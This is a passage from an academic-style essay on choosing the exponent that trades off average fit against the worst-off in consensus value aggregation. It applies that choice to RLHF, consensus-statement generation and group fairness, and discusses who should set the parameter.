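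The objection also exposes a problem in the consensus formula. Otsuka and Voorhoeve's case involves different possible outcomes for one person. A value system has several entries at once, and U_p applies the extra weight to each entry separately, while a prioritarian cares how badly each person fares overall. Suppose that Eva is 0.6 from the consensus on one question and agrees with it on another, while Ben is 0.3 away on both. Their gaps add up to the same amount, but at p = 2 Eva contributes 0.36 to the total and Ben 0.18. If Ben's gaps reached 0.4 on both questions, his total distance would be larger than Eva's, at 0.8, but he would still contribute less, at 0.32.

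Adding up each person's gaps before applying p, as the formula of Abia Alonso and colleagues allows, would avoid this. But adding them assumes that two gaps of 0.3 are as bad for someone as one gap of 0.6, and a designer who doubts that would need to ask people whether it is true.

### Priority or a different scale

Greaves's argument that well-being may have no settled scale helped Harsanyi, but it is a problem for prioritarians, who say that two equal benefits can differ in moral importance. If nothing determines when two benefits are equal, anyone can describe the prioritarians' rule as utilitarian. Similarly, p = 2 can express either priority for larger losses or a plain sum of losses that grow with the square of distance.

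A prioritarian can answer by measuring losses through choices between gambles. If Eva's choices show that her loss is proportional to distance, then p = 2 does give her larger losses priority. But this brings back Otsuka and Voorhoeve's objection, because a designer who uses p = 2 then departs from Eva's own attitude to gambles even when nobody else is involved. Restricting priority to conflicts between people meets both objections, because the two descriptions then recommend different things. A designer who believes in priority follows Eva's preference about her own gamble, while one who thinks her loss is the square of distance overrules it.

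### Why no exact p is right

A designer who accepts priority for people further from the consensus still has to choose a number for the formula. But Parfit warned that his own figures for the two children "misleadingly suggest precision", and he believed that, even in principle, there are no precise differences between how well off different people are.

The marginal weights provide a way to look for p. The designer can ask how many people, each 0.1 from the consensus, would have to move slightly further away to balance moving one person at 0.6 closer by the same amount. If the answer is n, then

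p = 1 + ln n / ln 6

An answer of 10 gives p = 2.3, and an answer of 100 gives p = 3.6. For the original five grades, the consensus switches from ranking B first to ranking A first at about p = 3.2, which corresponds to an answer of about 54. Answers of 50 and 60 people therefore lead to different rankings, although probably no one's moral convictions are precise enough to distinguish them.

The answers may not fit a single p. At p = 3, one person at 0.6 balances 36 people at 0.1 but only four at 0.3. Someone who thinks those numbers should be 36 and 10 would need p = 3 for the first comparison and p = 4.3 for the second. Lera-Leri and colleagues' transition point shows whether a consensus is nearer to the utilitarian or the egalitarian end. It doesn't help here because it depends on the opinions, not on how much priority anyone deserves.

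This imprecision does not justify choosing p = 1 or p = infinity instead. Choosing p = 1 also requires an exact judgment, that a person at 0.6 deserves no more weight than a person at 0.1. Economists who advise governments on giving extra weight to poorer households face the same difficulty, and some still take income into account.

A designer can compute the consensus over a range of settings and see which results change. For the European survey with population weights, Lera-Leri and colleagues' figures imply that the norm permitting adoption is misaligned at all three published settings from p = 2 upwards (2, 3 and infinity). Someone who is sure only that p should be at least 2 probably doesn't need a more precise value to assess that norm, but would need one to rank religiosity and permissiveness, because their order changes between 2 and 3.

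### A guaranteed maximum distance

Some compromises between the extremes do not use p. Ziętak describes measures that count only the k largest gaps, where k can range from one to all of them. If the five stakeholders minimise the sum of the three largest gaps, the consensus is 0.35. But with the two largest, every consensus from 0.30 to 0.60 ties, so this approach can leave the ranking undecided.

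A guaranteed maximum distance is easier to explain. The designer promises that nobody will be more than a distance D from the consensus and, within that limit, minimises the total distance:

minimise Σ w_i |R_i − R_S|, subject to |R_i − R_S| ≤ D for every i

On a single question, the solution is the median if the median meets the guarantee, and otherwise the closest point to the median that does. The guarantee cannot be smaller than half the distance between the extremes, which is 0.35 for the five stakeholders.

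| Guarantee D | Consensus | Total distance | Value ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.55 | 1.35 | A |
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.20 | tie |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.05 | B |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.90 | B |
| 0.60 or more | 0.30 | 0.80 | B |

The strictest guarantee reproduces the worst-off criterion, and a loose enough one reproduces the sum-of-distances criterion. Weights still affect the result within the limit. In the European survey with population weights, permissiveness comes first under any guarantee looser than 0.44, and religiosity under any stricter one, because Georgia's grade is 0.94. Stakeholders can understand and dispute a guarantee much more easily than an exponent.

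The guarantee treats a gap just inside the limit as acceptable and one just outside it as intolerable, but few people will experience gaps that way. Whenever it applies, it also ignores how many people hold each position. With a thousand people at 0.3 and one at 0.9, a guarantee that no gap exceeds 0.5 puts the consensus at 0.40, and it would do the same with a million people at 0.3. At p = 3, the consensus is 0.32 with a thousand people at 0.3 and almost exactly 0.30 with a million.

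In the Dutch value-option tables, a guarantee fails for the same reason as p = infinity, which is that every cell gets the same value. A guarantee of 0.8, for example, would put 0.2 in all thirty cells and give the municipality no information. A guarantee is therefore better suited to graded opinions from people who can say what they could not live with than to yes-or-no answers from a large population. An intermediate p keeps the cells distinct, with values from 0.004 to 0.452 at p = 2. The balance condition implies a range of about 0.06 to 0.48 at p = 3 and 0.35 to 0.49 at p = 10, with the cells in the same order each time.

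## The same choice in training and steering language models

Developers of language models also have to choose between serving people well on average and protecting whoever fares worst. They usually combine rewards instead of distances. A reward is a numerical estimate of how much someone approves of an output, such as an answer to a question.

### From distances to rewards

Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They show people pairs of answers, record which answer each person prefers, and train a reward model to predict these choices. They then adjust the language model so that its answers earn high rewards. The usual reward model assumes that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with probability

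exp(r_1) / (exp(r_1) + exp(r_2))

where r_1 and r_2 are the rewards of the two answers. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so people's choices do not supply a shared zero point. The worst-off criterion needs one because it compares levels, and the distance formula at least assumes one, at perfect agreement.

Rewards also differ from distances because a high reward does not show that an answer is close to a person's values. Two people with opposite value systems may both approve of a clear, well-sourced answer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that a reward function can capture even one person's values, except in narrow tasks where that person is willing to weigh them on a single scale. But a better answer can please everyone at once, whereas moving the consensus towards Eva always moves it away from Ana.

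Some methods turn rewards back into distances. *Projection Optimization* (2025) gives each group a target set of rewards. The developer can then aim for the region where all the targets overlap, or combine each group's distance from its own target.

Developers who train one reward model on everybody's choices also merge people's preferences, without choosing a rule for doing so. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this as an implicit aggregation rule and reports that it can resemble the Borda count, a voting method that scores an option by how many alternatives each voter ranks below it. Pooling also doesn't guarantee the highest total welfare, so calling ordinary RLHF utilitarian overstates what it does. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that, at the best possible weighting of training data, giving any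 one source slightly more weight would not affect total welfare. Standard RLHF guarantees only that these effects average out to zero, so giving some sources more weight and others less could still raise total welfare.

*The Sign Estimator* (2025) defends adding up users' utilities by arguing that widely accepted axioms support it. It also notes that its utilities are for outcomes that are certain, while Harsanyi's utilitarian theorem, which it relies on, concerns lotteries over outcomes. As with distances, a developer would have to learn how users feel about such lotteries before using Harsanyi's argument.

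### Consensus statements under several welfare functions

An early experiment put the choice to a direct test. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, asked small groups of people in Britain to write down their opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model with 70 billion parameters drafted 16 statements for each group, and a reward model predicted how strongly each member would agree with each draft. The system then selected the draft with the highest value of

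W = ( (1/n) Σ u_i^(1−α) )^(1/(1−α))

where u_i is the predicted agreement of person i. At α = 0 this is the average, and as α goes to infinity it becomes the lowest agreement in the group. The parameter α thus does for agreement what p does for distance. Bakker and colleagues assumed "for simplicity" that one person's agreement is comparable with another's.

Selecting by the average worked well even for dissenters. The selected statements had a higher average rating, and a higher lowest rating in the group, than statements from the same model without the selection step or from models that had only received instructions or examples. Group members started on different sides of about half of the questions. On 41% of those, at least one selected statement got some degree of agreement from every member.

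When Bakker and colleagues compared different welfare functions, they found no reliable difference in either the average or the lowest rating. They suggest that statements chosen for their average appeal already take minority views into account. The small size of the groups may also explain the result. One person's rating makes up a fifth of the average in a group of five, so a draft that offends anyone scores badly, but the same rating would barely change the average in a group of a thousand. The null result is therefore weak evidence about models that serve millions of people.

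### Building a statement for the least satisfied participant

Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, apply the worst-off criterion as a language model writes a statement one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, a base model given everyone's opinions proposes a few possible next tokens. The same model is also prompted to reflect each participant's opinion alone, and the probability it then assigns to a token is that participant's reward.

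A participant's score for a statement is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities, and the statement's score is the lowest among the participants:

score = min over i of Σ log π_i(token | text so far)

Suppose one token has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for two participants, and another has 0.25 for both. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, which gives 0.09 for the first token and 0.0625 for the second. The sum therefore favours the first token, while the worst-off criterion favours the second.

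Choosing the best token at each step can produce bland text, because a vague word rarely offends anyone. Blair and Larson therefore use two methods that look beyond the next token. Finite lookahead evaluates short continuations before choosing each token, and beam search extends several promising partial statements in parallel. Either can accept a controversial opening if a later qualification makes up for it.

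To compare the results, Blair and Larson average each participant's log-probabilities over the statement and convert the average into a perplexity. A perplexity of 4 means the tokens had a typical probability of one in four. They report the perplexity of the worst-served participant, where lower is better. The main test used three questions, with three runs each.

| Method | How it produces the statement | Worst participant's perplexity |
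|---|---|---|
| Beam search | Keeps the four best partial statements | 2.87 |
| Finite lookahead | Looks four tokens ahead | 4.18 |
| Best of four | Picks the draft with the lowest worst perplexity | 6.35 |
| Prompted Habermas Machine | Drafts four statements, with one round of simulated critique | 9.67 |
| Original Habermas Machine | Statement from an earlier, separately trained model | 15.69 |

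The Habermas Machine generates complete statements and then uses a voting procedure to choose among them. In a larger test with 41 participants but only one run, beam search reached 3.29, compared with 6.17 for the best of four drafts.

The best-of-four method also selects for the worst-served participant, so the fall from 6.35 to 2.87 comes from a better search for the same goal, not from using the worst-off criterion instead of the average. No method in the comparison maximised the participants' total score, and Blair and Larson do not report average perplexities, so the loss to the other participants is unknown.

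Even the advantage of the search depends on the test. In a second set of experiments, Gemma wrote statements on five questions, and both Gemma and Llama, the model from the main test, calculated perplexities. GPT-4.1 also ranked the six methods' statements on each participant's behalf. The last column gives the average of the worst ranks.

| Method | Perplexity, Gemma | Perplexity, Llama | Worst rank, GPT-4.1 |
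|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 50 | 7.43 | 7.58 | 3.33 |
| Best of 5 | 9.75 | 7.67 | 5.33 |
| Beam search | 7.84 | 10.16 | 5.07 |
| Finite lookahead | 8.01 | 8.49 | 5.80 |

Picking the best of 50 drafts beat beam search on all three measures. Beam search beat picking the best of five drafts when Gemma did the scoring, but did worse when Llama did. Some of beam search's apparent gain may therefore come from fitting Gemma's probabilities instead of the participants' opinions.

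One of the published statements also casts doubt on perplexity as a measure of satisfaction. Asked whether we live in a golden age of democracy, two participants said no, one said yes without qualification, and two thought things were good compared with the past or with other countries. The beam-search statement begins, "We are not living in a golden age of democracy", which contradicts the participant who said yes, even though the method is supposed to protect whoever is least satisfied.

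Averaging over tokens may explain this. If "not" has a probability of 0.01 for that participant, compared with 0.5 for a word she would expect, it raises her perplexity for a 45-token statement by only about 9%, even though it reverses the statement's meaning. When Blair and Larson compared the model's probabilities with people's ratings of statements about abortion, they found a positive but somewhat low correlation. Nobody asked human participants to rate the new consensus statements.

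Blair and Larson also propose choosing a statement by lottery, with probabilities that maximise the product of the participants' expected utilities rather than their sum or the utility of the worst-off person. Suppose four people want statement X and Eva wants statement Y, and each person gets a utility of 1 from their favourite and 0 from the other. If X has probability q, the product is q⁴(1 − q), which is highest at q = 0.8. Maximising the sum would always select X, and maximising the worst-off person's expected utility would give each statement a probability of one half.

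The lottery is core stable, which means that no group can do better by controlling only its proportional share of the probability. Eva is one of five participants, so her share could give Y a 20% chance. She can therefore object to the sum, which gives Y none. The other four could give X an 80% chance, so they can object to the worst-off criterion, which gives X 50%. Nobody can object to the 80–20 lottery. But it suits a group only if its members are willing to leave the wording to chance, and Blair and Larson advise treating their methods' outputs as material for discussion rather than binding decisions.

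### Replacing rewards with ranks

Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, object to summing rewards at all. A policy here is a rule that tells a system what to do in each situation. If we double all of Eva's rewards, the policy she likes best stays the same, so we cannot tell from her behaviour which set of rewards is right. Yet doubling them can change which policy has the highest total and which is best under the worst-off criterion.

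Their solution is to replace each person's reward with a rank. If Eva prefers a policy to 80% of all possible policies, its rank for her is 0.8, however large or small her rewards are. Alamdari and colleagues adapt four rules to these ranks:

- The Borda count selects the policy with the highest total rank.
- Max-quantile fairness selects the policy whose lowest rank is highest.
- Approval voting counts how many people have the policy among, say, their top 10%.
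- The proportional veto core gives each group a veto in proportion to its size. For example, 60% of the people can block a policy if they all prefer the same 40% of the alternatives to it.

They prove that some policy always has a rank of at least 1/e, or about 0.37, for everyone, however many people there are.

The first two rules involve the same choice between the sum and the worst-off, but apply it to ranks. Alamdari and colleagues tested the rules in a simulation where a system can inspect only one of five warehouses at a time and people care about different ones. The researchers assigned the size of each person's penalties at random, then judged all the rules on a common scale from 0 to 1. The Gini index measures inequality, with 0 meaning everyone does equally well. The geometric mean is higher when people do well and drops sharply if anyone gets almost nothing.

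| Rule | Gini, 5 people | Geometric mean, 5 people | Gini, 10 people | Geometric mean, 10 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total reward | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Highest minimum reward | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Borda count | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Max-quantile fairness | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

With five people, switching from rewards to ranks mattered far more than switching from the sum to the minimum. With ten, max-quantile fairness gave more equal results than the Borda count but a slightly lower geometric mean.

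The test favours ranks, however, because the differences in scale were random and the final comparison removed them. If Eva's rewards are twice as large because she needs the outcome twice as much, ranks discard that information. The results also don't show whether ranks are necessary, because the table omits a simpler remedy: rescaling everyone's rewards to run from 0 to 1 and then adding them up. Ranks also depend on how a designer describes the options. Listing the same action twice under different names changes the set of possible policies, and therefore everyone's ranks.

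### The average and the worst-served group

When there are many users, developers often compare groups instead of individuals. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to simulate the choices of two groups with different tastes, then trained single reward models on both groups' choices. They tested how often each model predicted a group's choice between two answers. The last column here, which is not in the paper, weights the groups by their share of the users.

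| Majority : minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority | Accuracy for the average user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2 : 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6 : 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10 : 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

When the majority outnumbers the minority ten to one, the model predicts the minority's choices less accurately than a coin toss would. Its average accuracy across users is still as good as when the groups are equal in size, so a developer who checked only the average would miss the problem.

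MaxMin-RLHF instead learns a separate reward model for each group. It repeatedly finds the group with the lowest reward and adjusts the language model to serve that group better. For three pairs of groups, Chakraborty and colleagues measured how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's. The single-reward figures come from the ten-to-one mixture.

| Pair of groups | Majority, single reward | Majority, MaxMin | Minority, single reward | Minority, MaxMin |
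|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.1% | 57.5% | 45.1% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 54.0% | 54.5% | 46.0% | 56.0% |
| 3 | 56.0% | 57.8% | 45.0% | 55.6% |

The minorities gained 10 to 15 percentage points and the majorities lost nothing. But MaxMin-RLHF both learns separate rewards and maximises the lowest one. Chakraborty and colleagues did not test a model that learns separate rewards and maximises their average, so the gain may come mostly from learning separate rewards.

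*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, a later paper by Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), makes this more plausible. They also separated different kinds of preferences when learning rewards. In a controlled, noise-free setting, overall accuracy rose from 46.9% to 67.9%, and the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups shrank from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. Utilitarians and Rawlsians can both support a change that improves the average and the position of the worst-off.

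They disagree only once such improvements run out. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) works through a case of this kind, which concerns different weightings of a model's objectives but applies equally to groups of people. Suppose a change raises the reward of most users by Δ and lowers the reward of the worst-served share ε by the same amount. The average changes by

(1 − ε)Δ − εΔ = (1 − 2ε)Δ

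With ε = 0.1 and Δ = 10 points, the average rises by 8 and the minimum falls by 10. The change is an improvement by the average whenever the losers are fewer than half, but never by the minimum. A developer can measure ε and Δ experimentally to find out how much the majority would have to give up for the minority, but no experiment can show whether it should, because any score used to pick a winner already gives the average or the minimum more weight.

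Maximising the minimum can also make training harder. *APPA* (2026) warns that learning may stall once the worst-served group improves, because the method ignores the rewards of every other group. APPA's method gives every group some weight and underserved groups more, then returns to a plain average when the groups' rewards are nearly equal. On one benchmark, its fairness index reached at least 0.999 out of 1, which means the groups' rewards were almost identical. Those rewards could still all be low, so a developer would need to check their level as well.

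### How the drawing of groups decides who is worst-off

A developer who protects the worst-served group must first decide what the groups are. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes studies that take the whole population as their reference from those that use countries and regions or smaller subgroups. An invented example shows how much that choice can matter. Three models serve equal numbers of younger and older people in the city and the country. The figures are average approval out of 10.

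| Model | Younger, city | Younger, country | Older, city | Older, country | Worst age group | Worst region | Worst of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Y | 7 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Z | 9 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

All three models have an average of 6, so they tie on the sum. Under the worst-off criterion, Y comes last if the developer groups people by age, X if the developer groups them by region, and Z if the developer uses all four groups. Z looks perfectly fair when people are grouped by age or by region, even though half of its users rate it 3.

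MaxMin-RLHF groups people by their preferences. It assigns each person to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrains each reward model on the people assigned to it, and repeats. In the experiments, it sorted all the users correctly by the fourth round. But Chakraborty and colleagues had simulated two distinct types of user and set the number of groups to two. If a third type had made up 5% of the users, the method would have had to place them in one of those two groups, where the average could have hidden their dissatisfaction. Grouping people by preference may also miss differences in need, since people who depend on a service can have the same tastes as people who hardly use it.

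Splitting a group can never raise the lowest average, because at least one of the parts does no better than the whole. Broad groups therefore make a system look fairer, just as national averages hid the dissenters within each country in the European survey. Blair and Larson instead treat every participant as a separate group, which avoids hiding anyone inside an average but protects only those who take part. Bakker and colleagues sometimes left out a participant's opinion without telling anyone, and those participants agreed with the resulting statement about half a point less than the others did on a seven-point scale.

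Smaller groups also make it harder to tell which group is worst off. Suppose a model has 60% approval in each of 20 groups, and a developer surveys 25 people from each. By chance alone, the lowest result will typically be around 42%, and the developer may retrain the model to help a group that was no worse off than the rest. With 2,500 people from each group, the lowest result would be about 58%.

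## Who should set the parameter

A developer can reduce sampling error by surveying more people, but somebody still has to decide how much the worst-served should count, because no amount of survey data settles that. Lera-Leri and colleagues leave this choice, the value of p, to "the decision-maker" and do not say who that is or where the authority to choose comes from.

### What the published guidance offers

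Lera-Leri and colleagues advise the decision-maker to start by plotting the transition points for the judgements and the preferences. In the mixed zone between the two points, one part of the consensus leans utilitarian and the other egalitarian. The decision-maker should also weigh the rise in the average gap between individuals and the consensus against the fall in the largest gap.

An official who already wants an egalitarian consensus can use the plots to find a suitable p. For an official who is unsure whether to want one, the plots show only the trade-offs of each choice, so a utilitarian and a Rawlsian can both accept the figures and still disagree about p.

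Abia Alonso and colleagues rate p = 1 best when the value systems are similar and p = infinity best when they differ widely, with intermediate values good in both cases. They call the choice of an intermediate p a "policy lever" and admit that finding the right one is hard.

This advice hardly matters when opinions are similar. If all five grades lay between 0.40 and 0.45, the median, mean and midpoint would too, and any p would do. When opinions are dispersed, p matters. The reason given for p = infinity is that it is fairest to outliers, but this assumes that fairness to outliers should come first, which utilitarians dispute. Abia Alonso and colleagues also warn that p = infinity may conflict with majority preferences when opinions are polarised, even though they rate it best for that case. Dispersion also doesn't show why people differ. The same spread can come from careless answers, which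 are a reason to lower p, or from unusual needs, which may be a reason to raise it.

Abia Alonso and colleagues confuse p with the weights when they suggest an intermediate p to boost the value systems of people on low incomes. Raising p helps people with unusual opinions, whatever they earn. Their suggestion responds to low turnout. The participatory budget in Paris attracted 137,622 voters in 2023, about 6.5% of residents, and they cite evidence that low participation benefits wealthier citizens.

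Suppose that half of a city's residents are rich and grade their preference for A over B at 0.3, while the other half are poor and grade it at 0.6. The city's average is 0.45. If 80 of 100 participants are rich, the participants' average, which is the consensus at p = 2, is 0.36. Raising p to 3 brings the consensus to 0.40, and p = infinity brings it to 0.45. But at p = infinity, one more rich participant with a grade of 0.0 would lower it to 0.30. Keeping p = 2 and giving each poor participant four times the weight of a rich one also produces 0.45, and adding the same extra participant barely changes it.

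### The developer

The developer is the obvious candidate to set p, because developers understand the method and can calculate its effects. *Finding our common moral values* (Abia, Serramia and Alonso, 2025) treats the choice between utilitarian, Rawlsian and intermediate aggregation as part of "ethics by design", which means building ethical principles into a system from the outset instead of correcting it later. A developer who fixes p before collecting any opinions also cannot pick it to produce a favoured result.

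A company that develops the system may have a commercial interest in how the parameter is set. If it earns money from each user, it has a reason to please the average user, even if a small group fares badly. The stakeholders also did not appoint the company and usually cannot remove it.

The best-known principles published by AI developers give no formula for weighing a large objection from a few people against small objections from many. OpenAI's Model Spec resolves conflicts between instructions by authority, ranking the company's own rules above those of business customers and users. Under Anthropic's constitution of January 2026, its models should act, where feasible, in ways that a wide variety of people could reasonably accept.

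In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The organisers favoured rules with a high "group-aware consensus", a measure that multiplies the rates of agreement in different opinion groups. If 90% of one group and 30% of another support a rule, it scores 0.27. A rule with 60% support in both scores 0.36, although the average support across the groups is the same. The measure is therefore a compromise between maximising average support, as a utilitarian would, and maximising support in the least supportive group, as an egalitarian would. The organisers chose this measure without putting it to a vote.

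Public participation does not settle who has the right to choose the rule. *Value pluralism and AI value alignment* distinguishes how a developer aggregates values from whether the result is legitimate, and argues that collective approaches can fall short of democratic legitimacy.

### Public authorities and inequality weights

An elected government has a better claim than a developer to set p for a public service. Voters can remove it, and the law can require it to explain its decisions. But a government usually owes its position to a majority, so a permanent minority may have little confidence that it will choose p fairly. An official who has seen the results can also choose p to get the policy they want. In the European data with population weights, the choice between p = 1 and p = 2 would determine whether the norm permitting adoption counts as aligned.

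Governments have experience of setting a comparable number. When they compare the costs and benefits of a project, they can give more weight to money that goes to poorer people. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising public spending, sets the weight of a group as

weight = (national median income / group's median income)^1.3

after adjusting incomes for the size and make-up of households. A pound for a group with half the national median income counts as £2.46, and a pound for a group with twice the median counts as 41p.

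The Treasury bases its figure of 1.3 on a review of international evidence. It describes the figure as an estimate of the elasticity of the marginal utility of income, which measures how quickly extra money becomes less useful as people get richer. The weights are therefore compatible with plain utilitarianism and do not depend on whether the same gain in welfare matters more for someone who is worse off.

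Even as a factual estimate, the number is uncertain. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* on discounting, which covers how to compare present and future benefits, assumes 1.0 for the corresponding elasticity of consumption and cites published estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. Suppose one project gives £1 million to a group with half the median income, and another gives £2 million to a group with the median income. With an exponent of 1.0, both projects have a weighted benefit of £2 million, but with 1.3 the first project's rises to £2.46 million.

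The British exponent estimates how money benefits people, and it cannot simply be carried over to value systems because nobody has shown that gaps between opinions behave the same way. The rules for using the exponent are more useful. Analysts must present weighted estimates beside unweighted ones, so that decision-makers can see what difference the weights make. According to Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger*, the latest edition also encourages analysts more strongly to use the weights where they are relevant.

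The United States briefly tried something similar. In November 2023, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal regulation for the White House, revised Circular A-4, its guidance on analysing regulations. *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (2025) reports that the revision added the option of weights based on the marginal utility of income. OMB (2023) had put the draft through public comment, external peer review and review by other agencies.

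The new circular applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to the remaining final rules from January 2025. OMB rescinded it in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. Two months later, OMB's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) revoked the 2023 guidance on the costs and benefits of federal programmes and restored the 1992 version.

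Consultation and expert review thus did not protect the American weights from a change of administration. Someone who values democratic control may approve, because a new government could openly reject its predecessor's judgement, but a minority that relied on the weights has less reason to. If a government set p for a consensus value system, an election could likewise change a norm from aligned to misaligned even though no stakeholder had changed their mind.

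### A vote on the exponent

The stakeholders could choose p themselves. This gives the people who must live with the consensus a say in how it affects them, but once they know the grades, they can tell which setting suits them.

Ana, whose grade is 0.2, would vote for p = 1, which puts the consensus at 0.30, the closest any setting gets to her grade. Ben and Cleo would also vote for p = 1 because their grade is 0.30. Dan would want a p of about 1.8, which puts the consensus at his grade of 0.40, and Eva would want p = infinity. Countries face the same incentives. In the European survey with population weights, moving from p = 1 to p = infinity widens the gap between the consensus preference for religiosity and Czechia's grade from 0.22 to 0.36, and narrows Georgia's gap from 0.50 to 0.36. Czechia therefore has a reason to argue for the utilitarian setting, p = 1, and Georgia for the egalitarian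 one, p = infinity.

If stakeholders choose p by majority vote, and each votes for the result closer to their own grade, p = 1 beats every setting that gives a different result. This holds for any single question with an odd number of equally weighted stakeholders, because p = 1 gives the median grade, and more than half of the stakeholders are always closer to the median than to any other consensus. A minority that wants a different setting to protect it from the majority would therefore lose the vote.

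Averaging the votes does not avoid the problem. The five votes are 1, 1, 1, about 1.8 and infinity, so their mean is infinite and Eva's choice wins. If the stakeholders voted on 1/p instead, which puts the same settings on a scale from 1 to 0, the mean would be about 0.71, or p = 1.4, and the midpoint of the extreme votes would be 0.5, or p = 2. They would first have to agree on how to combine their votes, and a vote on that would need its own rule.

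A rule that chose itself could stop this regress. *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorems*, published by Semih Koray in 2000, explores this idea. In its setup, people rank voting rules by the outcomes those rules would produce, then use one of the rules to choose among them. A rule is self-selective if it picks itself. Koray showed that when people have strict rankings of at least three options, the only rule that treats all options alike, respects unanimous preferences and picks itself in every case is a dictatorship. A dictatorship always picks itself because it gives the dictator their favourite outcome, and only the dictator's ranking counts.

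The consensus formula uses the sizes of gaps as well as rankings, so Koray's result does not apply to it. But self-selection is then too easy. The table shows how the results of three settings score on each of the three criteria, using the five original grades. Lower scores are better.

| Criterion used to choose p | Consensus at p = 1 (0.30) | Consensus at p = 2 (0.42) | Consensus at p = ∞ (0.55) | Setting chosen |
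|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total distance | 0.80 | 0.96 | 1.35 | 1 |
| Total squared distance | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 2 |
| Largest distance | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.35 | ∞ |

Anyone who uses one of these criteria to choose p will choose the p that matches it, because the consensus at each p is by definition the one with the lowest score under that p. A utilitarian who applies the sum to the choice of p will confirm p = 1, and a Rawlsian who applies the worst-off criterion will confirm p = infinity. Both are consistent, so consistency is no reason to prefer one over the other.

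### An exponent for each person

Lera-Leri and colleagues propose, as future work, letting each individual choose their own ethical principle before aggregation. They expect that this may require new aggregation functions.

If each person chose their own p, the program could raise each person's gap to that power and then minimise the sum. But gaps are never larger than 1, and raising a number below 1 to a high power makes it smaller. If Eva is 0.6 from the consensus, her gap contributes 0.6 to the sum at p = 1 but only about 0.006 at p = 10. She would lose nearly all her influence by choosing the setting that should protect people far from the consensus. If the others chose p = 1, the consensus would stay at 0.30.

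Her choice could instead count as an opinion about how the program should treat everyone. The program would then need a rule for combining five opinions about p, which leads back to the vote.

### Limits that stakeholders set

People may find it easier to say how far they are willing to move than to choose an exponent. In the method of Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues, each person has one limit for judgements and another for the weights they give to values. The program links people whose differences are within both their limits. In each round, everyone moves towards the people they are linked to, while a second force pulls them back towards their original opinions. The program cuts a link if two people are too far apart and adds one if they come close enough. Each group that remains linked reaches its own agreement.

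This lets people refuse an agreement, which no setting of p allows. But in their experiments, Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues did not ask anyone for a limit. They calculated the distances between all pairs of stakeholders and gave everyone the same limits, taken from those distances.

| Limit | Groups, Dutch participants | Groups, European countries |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of all distances are smaller | 45 | 11 |
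| Half are smaller | 8 | 2 |
| Three quarters are smaller | 3 | 1 |
| The largest distance | 1 | not tested |

With the tightest limits, the Dutch participants split into one large group and many small ones, often with a single member. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues preferred the eight groups as a compromise between a good fit and a result that people can interpret.

They compared the results with the single consensus at p = 1 and p = infinity. As the limits became tighter, more Dutch participants received high utility scores. In the European data, even two groups produced a much narrower range of scores than either single consensus. But this comparison favours smaller groups. If each person formed their own group, everyone would match their group's agreement perfectly without having agreed with anyone else. The new method also maximises the same utility function used for the scores, while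 the two settings of p minimise different quantities.

The method does not remove the choice of an exponent either. Each group's agreement maximises the sum of its members' utilities, and utility falls with the square of distance, so within a group the method works like p = 2 with unequal weights. In the paper's example, four friends rate a private car at 7, 3, 3 and 1 for safety, and safety makes up 20%, 60%, 30% and 40% of their respective value weights. If all four joined one group, the agreed rating would be about 3.1, against a plain average of 3.5, and the friend who cares most about safety would have half the influence. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues leave a version with adjustable ethical principles to future work.

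The final agreement can also fall outside a person's limit, because the program checks the limit only against other people's current positions. Suppose five people start at 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and each has a limit of 0.15. Everyone is close enough to their neighbours that all five can stay linked and settle at about 0.2. That is about 0.2 from where the people at the two ends started, which is more than they said they would accept. A designer who wants to honour the limits would have to check the result against everyone's original position.

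Several agreements are useful when a government can act differently in different places. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that a municipality could offer different energy policies in areas where different groups predominate. A single power station or a national law still needs one decision, and so does a policy for groups whose members live next door to one another.

### A citizens' panel

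A panel of residents could choose p after hearing the arguments, questioning experts and seeing worked examples, and then explain its decision to everyone else. Policymakers developed the six policy options in the Dutch energy consultation with a similar panel of 45 citizens. Before the consultation opened, the same people could also have discussed how to combine the answers.

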